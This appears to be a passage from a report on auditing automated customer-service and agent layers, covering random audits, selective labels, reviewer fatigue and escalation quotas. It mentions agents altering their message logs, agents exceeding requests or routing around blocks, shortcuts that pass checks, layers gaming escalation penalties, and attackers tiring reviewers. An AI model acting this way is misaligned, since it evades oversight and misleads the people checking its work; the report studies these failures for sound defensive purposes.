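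These are associations, and good management could explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. In the earlier version, companies that used their hotlines actively were more profitable, and in a subsample of large companies, those with weaker governance used theirs less. The data also came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems, although the researchers did the analysis. More reports are not always better. Stubben and Welch mention that an employee who expects to be fired may file a frivolous complaint to gain legal protection. Similarly, a badly tuned chatbot may escalate questions it could have answered.

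According to Crowell & Moring's *A Focus On Multinationals Adding Enterprise Value Through Global Whistleblower Protocols*, the median number of internal reports per 100 employees fell between 2019 and 2020, for the first time in the history of NAVEX's annual survey. Reports of retaliation rose sharply. Fear of retaliation could have kept people quiet, but many employees had also started working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic and would have seen less misconduct there. The drop fits both explanations, and the rise in retaliation reports is a reason to investigate the first.

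### Why companies with mature safeguards report more rollbacks

A 2026 survey by Sinch, which sells communications software to businesses, found a similar pattern among companies that use AI agents to deal with customers. Of those that had deployed an agent, 74% had later withdrawn or shut one down because of a governance failure, such as exposing a customer's personal data. Among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature, the figure was 81%. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) attributes the difference to better monitoring, which lets these companies see failures that others miss.

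This may be true, but the survey cannot establish it. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the survey asked 2,527 senior managers at companies with at least 1,000 employees about their own organisations. To show that monitoring explains the difference, researchers would need a count of the failures each company missed, which managers cannot supply. Sinch also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need better monitoring.

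The difference has several other possible explanations:

- **More agents in use.** The survey asked whether a company had ever withdrawn an agent, and a company with more agents has more chances to do so. If each agent had a one-in-five chance of withdrawal, a company with six agents would have a 74% chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with eight would have an 83% chance. Sinch reports that in financial services the companies with the most mature safeguards are also the furthest along in deployment.
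- **Safeguards that followed a failure.** A company that had to shut down an agent may have built better safeguards afterwards. The rollback would then have led to the maturity.
- **Stricter standards.** Two companies may see the same error, and the one with stricter rules may withdraw the agent while the other leaves it running.
- **A different mix of companies.** Rollback rates ranged from 63% in North America to 83% in the Asia-Pacific region, and from 66% in technology to 85% in professional services. If companies that call their safeguards mature are more common in places with high rates, that alone could produce a seven-point difference.

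Counting rollbacks per agent, within one industry and region, would remove much of the effect of the number of agents deployed and the mix of companies. Knowing when each company built its safeguards would show whether they came before or after its first rollback. Even then, no one could tell stricter standards from better monitoring without checking a sample of the conversations that the companies had raised no concerns about.

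## Auditing a random sample of contained cases

A company can have people check a random sample of contained cases to estimate how often its automated layer fails unnoticed. This *audited sample* doesn't depend on the layer escalating a case or the customer complaining, so an escalation penalty cannot shrink it.

The sample mainly restores the warning that people lost. In the example of 100,000 cases, the $3 penalty leaves 9,500 failures among 95,000 contained cases, and a sample of 400 would contain about 40 of them. Employees can fix those 40, but the other 9,460 customers are no better off unless the company uses what it learned to find them or change the layer.

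### Why escalated cases cannot stand in for the rest

Employees' corrections show how often the layer would have been wrong on the cases it escalates, but this failure rate can differ from the rate on contained cases. Under the $3 penalty, the failure rate is 60% on escalated cases and 10% on contained cases.

Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, and its standard example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant detained before trial has no opportunity to miss the court date, so nobody learns whether they would have. Records of outcomes therefore cover only the defendants whom judges released. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one. With a chatbot, the missing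 outcomes are those of the cases it did not escalate to a human.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. A lenient judge's records include outcomes for some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained. A company could similarly run two versions of its chatbot with different escalation thresholds. The version that escalates more would show how the other performs on cases between the two thresholds. But neither would provide information about the cases that both keep, including those where the chatbot is confident but wrong.

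Statistical corrections have the same gap. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only under two assumptions. First, among cases with the same recorded details, whether anyone sees the outcome must be unrelated to the outcome. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being seen. If the decision-maker used information that is not in the records, only partial answers are possible. A layer with a fixed threshold breaks the second assumption, since a case above the threshold never reaches a person. Random auditing makes both assumptions true, because the company gives every contained case a known chance of being checked.

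### Drawing and judging the sample

An audit has five steps:

1. **Define failure before reading any cases.** The definition should separate ordinary failures from serious ones, such as a customer losing money, and allow reviewers to answer "cannot tell". Reviewers also need more than the conversation. The double-charged customer's chat shows only a link and a closed window, and it takes her account record to show that nobody refunded her.
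2. **Draw at random from all contained cases.** The list must include sessions that timed out and customers who left without replying. Someone other than the vendor or the manager who has to meet the target should make the draw.
3. **Hide the layer's confidence from reviewers.** A reviewer who knows that the layer was 98% sure may be readier to agree with it.
4. **Estimate the failure rate and its margin of error.** Cases marked "cannot tell" need a separate count, because leaving them out would treat them as no worse than the rest.
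5. **Act on a limit set in advance.** The company decides beforehand which failure rate will make it change the layer, and who has the authority to order the change.

Defining failure is harder for agents that carry out long tasks, because they can reach a right answer by a wrong method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe such a case from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent passed. The team noticed the error only when it reviewed how the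 agent had worked.

An audit that checked only the result would have recorded a success, but the same shortcut would fail on a group whose chosen fly was unusual. Whether to count the shortcut as a failure depends on whether the company will rely on the method again.

Reviewing the method can take a lot of time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents worked out the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. They exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read it. If $5 pays for seven and a half minutes of work, each such case would cost $20 to check, and a sample of 400 would cost $8,000 instead of $2,000.

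Asking the agent to explain what it did would be quicker, but Passi and Singh consider its explanations a poor substitute because they are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They recommend instead that organisations adopt an agent only if they get access to its logs and the right to an independent assessment. If a company lacks these rights, its vendor may be the only one able to draw the sample.

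### How many cases to check

For a simple random sample of *n* cases with a failure rate *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

With a failure rate of 10% and 400 cases, the margin is 2.9 percentage points. The company would estimate that about 7% to 13% of its contained cases failed, or 6,700 to 12,300 cases. At $5 a case, the audit costs $2,000, a tenth of what the $3 penalty costs the company. The margin hardly depends on how many cases the layer contained, so a company with ten times as many would need about the same sample.

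The company can also use the estimate to calculate *f*, the share of errors that are discovered without an audit. If customers reported 1,900 failures and the estimated total is 9,500, *f* is about 0.2. Given the margin of error, it could be between 0.15 and 0.28.

Detecting a change in the failure rate takes a much larger sample than measuring the rate once, because the rates before and after the change are both uncertain. Without the penalty, 7.1% of contained cases failed. A company needs about 1,400 cases from before the change and 1,400 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7.1% to 10%, with the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm. With 400 from each period, it would detect that rise only about one time in three, and it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rate had reached about 13%.

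A company with a limited budget is better off auditing the cases that the layer has only recently begun to keep. In the example, the layer fails on 15% of these 10,000 cases if it has improved and on 35% if it is responding to a penalty. A sample of 100 would easily distinguish the two, since the margins of error are about 7 and 9 points. In practice, as with repeat contacts, the company would have to sample the subjects where escalation has fallen most. The sample would then include some cases that the layer had always kept, which would make the difference smaller.

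| What the company wants to know | Cases to check | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate, to within about 3 points | 400 | $2,000 |
| Whether the rate rose from 7.1% to 10% | 1,400 in each of two periods | $14,000 |
| Whether the layer fails on 15% or 35% of newly kept cases | 100 | $500 |
| Whether serious failures are rarer than about 1 in 1,000 | 3,000, with none found | $15,000 |

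The last row follows from the rule of thumb that if reviewers find no serious failures in *n* cases, the true rate is very probably below 3 / *n*. A higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples. After 3,000 clean cases, the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which still allows for up to 95 serious failures among its 95,000 contained cases. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 would have only a 26% chance of including one. Random sampling therefore measures common failures well but is likely to miss rare disasters.

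### Over-sampling risky cases

A company is more likely to find serious failures if it samples more heavily from the cases likely to contain them, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 95 of the 95,000 contained cases are serious failures, and 80 of those are among the 5,000 conversations in which customers mention a disputed payment. A simple random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about one serious failure. A sample of 500 conversations that mention a dispute and 500 that don't would contain about eight.

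| Conversations | Contained cases | Serious failures | Cases checked | Cases that each checked one represents | Average number of serious failures found | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a disputed payment | 5,000 | 80 | 500 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Do not | 90,000 | 15 | 500 | 180 | 0.083 | 15 |

Each checked case counts for as many cases as it represents. Eight failures found among the disputes count as 80, and an occasional failure found elsewhere counts as 180. Averaged over repeated samples, the estimate equals the true total of 95. A company that ignored these weights would divide eight failures by the 1,000 checked cases and report a failure rate of 0.8%, eight times the true rate.

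The estimate of serious failures is right on average but can be well off in any given month. In 11 samples out of 12, reviewers find no serious failure outside the disputes, so the estimate omits those failures entirely. In the remaining sample they usually find one, and its weight adds 180 to the estimate. Over-sampling for one purpose also reduces precision for others. For estimating the overall failure rate, this sample of 1,000 is only about as precise as 555 cases drawn with equal chances.

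The social network Pinterest does this on a large scale to find posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws a sample every day. A post is more likely to be drawn if many people saw it or if Pinterest's safety software rates it as risky. The formula adds a small constant to the risk rating, so even a post rated as harmless can be drawn. Each sampled post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. With the same number of checks, the share of violations was 6 to 11.4 times as large in samples weighted by risk as in samples weighted by views alone, depending on the policy.

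Because the weights correct for the selection, a poor risk rating makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A company could therefore use its layer's confidence to choose which cases to audit, even if the layer is overconfident, as long as reviewers don't see that confidence and every case has some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues also found that the share of views going to violating content was only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed user reports.

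### Facebook's two measures of hate speech

Facebook has published a measure of the content its systems caught alongside an estimate of what they missed. Of the hate speech that Facebook removed in 2021, its software had found more than 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company began reporting the figure. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If users post 1,000 hateful messages and the company removes 40 of them, including 39 that its software found first, the rate is 97.5%, but 960 messages remain.

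Meta, Facebook's parent company, therefore treats *prevalence*, the share of all views that went to violating content, as its main measure. It estimates prevalence by having people label a sample of views, with higher sampling rates where violations are more likely. Two people may label the same view, and a third decides if they disagree. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. The sample covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views but leaves out private messages, so the estimate doesn't cover harassment there. Similarly, a company that audits its chat channel but not its phone bot would miss problems in phone calls.

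According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The ranges do not overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall. A simple random sample would need about 1.1 million views to produce a range that narrow, which helps explain why Meta over-samples.

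The estimate may also change because reviewers judge cases differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in several kinds of violation largely to better reviewer training and review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples, so users may have seen no more violating content than before. An auditing company can check for this by having its reviewers rejudge a fixed set of old cases each period, mixed in with the new ones.

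Prevalence also doesn't show what share of violations a company catches. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* reports that Facebook dealt with only 3% to 5% of hate speech, according to internal documents released by former employee Frances Haugen. Facebook rejected this and pointed to its prevalence figures. But hate speech can be a tiny share of all views even if the company removes very little of it, so the low prevalence did not refute the estimate.

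For a chatbot, a company can calculate both figures. In the example, adding the audit's estimate of 9,500 contained failures to the 3,000 that employees corrected gives 12,500 failure-bound cases, of which 24% reached a person.

### What reviewers miss

An audit counts only the failures that reviewers recognise, and people often overlook errors in work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

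Few participants relied on the checks alone. In 65 of the 71 cases they also did something else, such as running the program on an example or asking the agent to review its work. But only 35 cases produced evidence that could expose the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it. Similarly, a reviewer who rereads a chatbot's answer and finds it clear and polite may not have seen any evidence that could expose an error in the customer's account.

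These figures do not show how often a trained auditor would miss a failure. The participants were checking work they wanted to hand in, and researchers had planted the defects. Success also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a company would have to measure how often its auditors catch its own kinds of failure. It can do this by adding cases with known errors to the sample.

Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction that uses this measurement. If reviewers catch a share *a* of failures and wrongly mark a share *b* of correct cases as failures, then

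true rate = (measured rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of failures and wrongly mark 2% of correct cases as failures. If the true failure rate is 10%, they would report 8.8%, which the formula corrects to 10%. The correction matters most when reviewers' accuracy changes. Before the penalty, when the true rate was 7.1%, they would have reported 6.8%. If the penalty raised the true rate to 10% while their catch rate fell to 50%, perhaps because they were tired or rushed, they would again report 6.8%, and the reported rates would show no effect from the penalty.

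More time and feedback may help reviewers catch defects. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. Neither comparison shows cause and effect, since fixing a defect takes extra time, and practice alone could explain the improvement. A company that tells its reviewers which planted errors they missed can at least find out whether their catch rate rises.

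### Keeping the sample representative

The estimate is valid only if the layer handles audited cases like all the others. It could behave differently on audited cases if staff mark conversations for review while they are still open, or if audits always cover the same hours or region. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because developers who train the layer on audited cases would improve it most on the kinds of case the audits cover.

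The layer cannot recognise which cases will be audited if the sample is drawn after they end, from records it cannot edit. The records must be protected because some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter their message logs in July 2026. People can still prepare for an audit. A manager who knows that reviewers will look at March's cases can raise the escalation threshold in March and lower it in April. Auditing a few random cases every week removes that option and gives earlier warning of a change.

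### U.S. Bank's abandoned tests

An audit is of little use if the person who receives the results has a reason to ignore them. U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, tested cases that its monitoring system had not sent to staff. The bank repeatedly found failures, then stopped the tests.

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. U.S. Bank used software that raised alerts for investigators to examine. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the bank capped the number of alerts from the six most productive of its 22 search rules. The caps allowed it to employ fewer people. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators.

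From 2007, employees also investigated a sample of the alerts that fell just below the caps. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions they reviewed had led to a suspicious activity report. U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* reports figures ranging from more than 25% to as much as 80% across the tests. The employees repeatedly asked for more resources and lower thresholds. The bank stopped testing in April 2012 and kept the caps until 2014.

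When the bank later re-examined six months of transactions without these limits, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 reports, about 9 for every 100 alerts, compared with 50% in the tests. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one report can cover several alerts, but the way the bank chose its test cases probably explains part of the gap. It tested alerts just below a cap, which the software had rated the most suspicious of those it withheld. Testing these alerts is a good way to decide whether a cap is too low, but estimating how many failures there are among all the withheld cases would take a random sample from the whole range.

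A better sample would not have helped, because people at the bank already knew about the problem. In 2013 employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the bank's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to them before it was shown. The bank's regulator had also recommended an independent check of the software, and in 2010 it criticised the bank for assigning the check to someone whose main job was running the software.

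In 2018 the bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank agreed to pay a further $70 million to FinCEN. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, order it to repeat its work or demand an independent review. For an audited sample, this should not be the person whose bonus depends on containment, and the reviewers should send the results to both people at the same time.

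## Setting a minimum, a maximum or a budget for escalations

U.S. Bank capped its alerts so that it could employ fewer investigators. A company worried about hidden failures can instead require its automated layer to escalate at least a certain number of cases. Both rules are *escalation quotas*, with the minimum called a *floor* and the maximum a *ceiling*. A *budget* fixes the amount of staff time and has the layer use it on the cases where a person helps most.

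A minimum escalation rate works against a containment target, while a maximum reinforces it. A company that allows its chatbot to escalate at most 5% of cases has in effect set a containment target of 95%.

### Meeting a floor with easy cases

In the example of 100,000 cases, the $3 penalty cuts escalations from 15,000 to 5,000. If the company then requires at least 15% of cases to be escalated, the layer must escalate 10,000 more, but it can choose which ones.

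| Extra cases the layer escalates | Escalations | Hidden failures | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because there is no floor | 5,000 | 9,500 | $215,000 |
| 10,000 of its easiest cases | 15,000 | 9,300 | $261,000 |
| 10,000 contained cases drawn at random | 15,000 | 8,500 | $245,000 |
| The 10,000 cases with a 65% chance of success | 15,000 | 6,000 | $195,000 |

The containment rate is 85% in each of the last three rows. The easiest cases come from the group that the layer gets right 98% of the time, so employees spend $50,000 worth of time preventing 200 errors that would have cost $4,000. Easy cases may take less time, but even at $2 each the company would pay $231,000, more than without the floor.

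A layer that still loses $20 from its score for every error would meet the minimum by escalating the cases it is least certain about, because that reduces its penalties most. There would have to be another reason to pad the count with easy cases. A vendor whose client counts corrections looks better if it sends easy cases, because employees correct the layer on only 200 of the 10,000 easiest cases but on 3,500 of the 10,000 in the 65% group. Easy cases also keep average handle time low. Or a manager who is short of the minimum near the end of the month may transfer every question about opening hours.

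The right floor also changes with the layer. If an update raises accuracy on the 65% group to 85%, the company needs only 5,000 escalations. A 15% floor would then cost at least $10,000 more than no floor, even if the layer picked the best remaining cases to escalate. A company can't copy another's floor either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, so a 30% floor would have been enough only for the second.

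Some minimums are based on steps instead of cases. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. A step limit restricts how far an agent can go unobserved, but the agent could still do harm before the limit, for example by deleting a file at the sixth step when a person only checks at the tenth.

### Naming the cases that must reach a person

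Padding is harder if the company names the kinds of case a person must handle, because a layer can't then substitute a question about opening hours for a disputed payment. In the earlier auditing example, 80 of the 95 serious failures were among the 5,000 contained conversations that mentioned a disputed payment. Sending all 5,000 to employees would cost $25,000, or about $313 for each serious failure prevented, not counting the ordinary errors they would also prevent. The other 15 serious failures would go undetected.

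Coding agents use similar rules for actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second model, the classifier, checks the coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. The classifier has more than 20 default rules against actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage or switching off logging. When it blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

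Such a rule works only if something recognises the named case. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and with so small a sample the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to clean up a set of code changes is not permission to overwrite the project's history. A rule based on a plain fact, such as a refund above $500, requires less interpretation.

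The agent may also get the same result by a method that nobody named. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside the permitted workspace. Agents also look for alternatives after a user denies a request, so a company should name outcomes, such as data leaving its network, as well as particular commands.

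### Why more escalation can be less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, the June 2026 paper that assumes reviewers get tired, simulates how safety changes as a guard escalates more. It uses 125 actions a coding agent might propose, such as deleting a folder or deploying software. The author, Emre Turan, judged 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulated guard escalated every action that scored above a threshold.

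In the simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in her first *C* reviews, where *C* is her capacity. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, her chance is 50% at the fiftieth review. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
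|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Below the safest rate, the guard lets too many dangerous actions run without review, and above it, the reviewer is too tired to stop the ones she sees. Turan states that this pattern follows from the assumption about fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The 125 actions were also deliberately difficult, and the guard was so poor at telling the safe ones from the dangerous ones that it had to escalate almost every safe action to catch all the dangerous ones.

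These figures don't support a low maximum, since the safest setting still sent the reviewer about two-thirds of the actions. A company also can't use them to set its own maximum, because reviewers can handle only a certain number of reviews, so the best percentage depends on how many actions arrive.

Reviewers may also get too few cases. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) developed the tiring-reviewer model that Turan builds on in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated reviewer warms up before tiring, for example going from 90% accuracy to 100% and then down towards 70%. Zhang and colleagues train the layer with both a minimum and a maximum workload for the person. Training adds a growing penalty on escalation if the layer escalates too often, or on keeping cases if it escalates too rarely.

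The best evidence on human reviewers comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

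The fall fits the fatigue model, although each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The starting point doesn't fit, because a fresh reviewer in Turan's model catches everything, while Anthropic's fresh testers missed about five out of six planted commands. If that holds elsewhere, cutting the number of requests would help less than the model implies, because most misses happen before anyone is tired. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than they would at work, but real users don't seem much more vigilant, as they approve 97% of such requests.

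Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers had caught only six of the commands it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943. The human check added almost nothing in this test, but Anthropic sells the product that performed better. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A minimum that produces too many requests can also lead people to stop requiring approval, and then no one may review the agent's actions at all. In 80 of 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), users had let the agent act without asking. Some users do this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

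### False alarms when real problems are rare

When few cases are dangerous, even an accurate guard escalates mostly harmless ones. Anthropic's two-stage classifier allows a comparison between a guard that flags freely and a more selective one. The fast first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

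Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and a person reviews every flag instead of the software blocking the action.

| What the person reviews | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the first stage flags | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Only what both stages flag | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The person has to read about 8,100 more requests to see ten more dangerous actions. If only ten of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, about 98% of even the selective guard's flags would be false alarms.

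People also miss more when real problems are rare. This low-prevalence effect occurs even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who missed 30% of the 93 dangerous actions in the longer list would catch 65. If the software blocked what both stages flagged, it would stop 83. Searching images is a different task from reading commands, so this shows only how a longer list can do worse than a shorter one.

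Adding reviewers may not reduce missed cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which individuals missed 51.1% of the real cases on average when these made up 10% of the total. If three such people judged each case independently and the majority decided, they would miss 51.7%. Acting whenever any one of them raised a concern would cut misses to 13% but multiply the false alarms.

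### What happens above a ceiling

Reviewers' limits can justify a maximum on escalations, but its effect depends on what the layer does with the cases above it. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the experts' queue has a maximum length, and once it is full the system gives its own answer, however likely that answer is to be wrong. The alternative is to make the case wait. An agent can usually wait until morning for approval to delete a database, but a customer locked out of her account may not be able to wait that long.

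An attacker can also exploit a ceiling on escalations if actions above it proceed without review. Turan simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the guard escalates 88% of harmless actions, the malicious one gets through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalates 26% of them, it takes about 100 harmless actions to reach that rate. Under a hard ceiling, the attacker could get the malicious action through by using up the day's allowance of escalations, without having to tire the reviewer.

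A fixed ceiling on escalations is too low on quiet days, when employees have time for more cases, and too high on busy days, when cases pile up. Saketos and colleagues compared a policy that takes the queue into account with one that ignores it. Taking account of the queue brought no benefit when experts cleared each case before the next arrived, but became essential when cases piled up.

Like a lower threshold, a ceiling can hide a decline in the layer's accuracy. If the company in the example allows exactly 15,000 escalations and accuracy on the 80% group falls to 70%, the queue stays the same size, but failures among contained cases rise from 6,000 to 7,500.

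### Paying people to stay alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that a reviewer's attention becomes more expensive as AI improves. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the reviewer of a reliable system spends effort on work that is almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep her checking rises sharply. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company may respond by delaying its use of AI, accepting occasional failures without human review, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

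Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong and *e* the reviewer's effort, between 0 and 1. In their simplest case she catches a share *e* of the errors, and her effort costs her *e*²/2. If the employer pays *R* for each correct final answer, a little more effort raises her expected pay in proportion to *R* × *p* and costs her in proportion to *e*. She therefore stops at *e* = *R* × *p*, and an employer who wants effort *e* has to pay

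*R* = *e* / *p*.

If we measure these amounts in dollars, catching 80% of errors costs her 32 cents of effort per case. The employer must pay $8 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and $80 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Nearly all of that pay goes to answers that were already right before she checked them. Yin and colleagues show that the required pay grows without limit as the AI's error rate falls, under any rule that rewards only accuracy, including random checks, although more elaborate rules may slow the growth.

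The proof assumes that pay never falls below zero and that the reviewer cares only about pay and effort. An employer can also dismiss someone who lets errors through, and many people take pride in careful work. But according to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Neither source tests this on working reviewers.

A minimum number of escalations would make the problem worse if the layer met it by adding easy cases. Suppose employees see the layer's proposed answer and can accept it. Under the $3 penalty, 60% of the proposed answers in the queue are wrong. After the layer adds 10,000 easy cases, that share falls to 21%, and the pay needed to get the same effort from employees rises from $1.33 to $3.75 per correct answer. A minimum helps only if it adds cases the layer often gets wrong.

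In theory, planted cases help more. Yin and colleagues propose that the employer replace the AI's answer with a known wrong one in a random share of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one they correct. The reviewer's effort then depends on the share of planted cases and the size of the bonus, no longer on *p*. With 5% planted cases, a $16 bonus produces the same effort of 0.8, and the bonuses average 64 cents per case however good the AI is. The best planted errors are the AI's own past mistakes, because a reviewer can't recognise them without checking. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on real survey and protein data but simulated the reviewers with their own formula.

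Experiments with people are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, such as forcing people to slow down or to work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting planted cases (catch trials) did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. These studies changed how often people saw targets, which is different from paying a bonus for each one found. Even if planted cases don't improve attention, they still measure it, as they do for auditors.

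### Spending a budget where a person helps most

To rank cases under an escalation budget, a company needs to know how often an employee can correct an error and how long that takes, as well as the chance that the layer is wrong. Suppose the layer has a 60% chance of being wrong on one case, but an employee can correct the error only a quarter of the time and needs 15 minutes. On another case, the layer has a 35% chance of being wrong, and an employee can always correct the error in five minutes. If an error costs $20, escalating the first case saves an average of 20 cents per minute of the employee's time, and escalating the second saves $1.40.

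Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They calculate review value by multiplying the chance of error by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value selected almost the same number of wrong answers, close to the maximum of 144. But about 102 of the answers selected by review value could be repaired from the available evidence, compared with 43 of those selected by risk alone.

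The gain came partly from neglecting other errors. The review-value ranking never selected an answer that overstated how far a claim applied, because such errors are hard to fix, and it left more of the severe errors unreviewed. The researchers assigned the scores for impact and ease of repair, and the study had no human participants. If a company ranked cases this way, its employees would never see one class of failure. It would find these failures if it set aside part of the budget to review a random sample of the cases that the ranking passes over.

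The company can also budget for mistakes instead of staff time. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a system that sets its escalation point based on how many wrong actions the user will accept. On benchmark questions, the system handled up to 84% of cases alone and got 96% of those right. On the hardest datasets, it escalated instead. Where it did act, it made only 9% to 12% of the permitted errors, so it was probably escalating many cases that it could have handled itself.

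If the layer gets worse, a limit on errors sends more cases to people, whereas a ceiling on escalations leaves more errors with customers. In the example, a limit of 6,000 errors would make the queue grow after the drop in accuracy. This works only if someone keeps measuring the errors, because a layer that estimates its own errors will appear to stay within the limit even when it doesn't.

### Choosing a design

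| Design | When it fits | What to measure beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on the number of cases | For a limited time, when a company knows that its layer is holding cases back | How often employees correct the layer on the added cases |
| Mandatory escalation of named kinds | Errors are serious, and records identify the cases | Named cases that the layer kept |
| Ceiling | Reviewers are overloaded, and the excess can wait | Number of cases above the ceiling and how long they wait |
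| Budget of staff time | Staff time is scarce, and the layer can rank cases reliably | Failures in a random sample of the cases not chosen |
| Limit on errors | The company can check outcomes regularly | Actual errors, from an audited sample |

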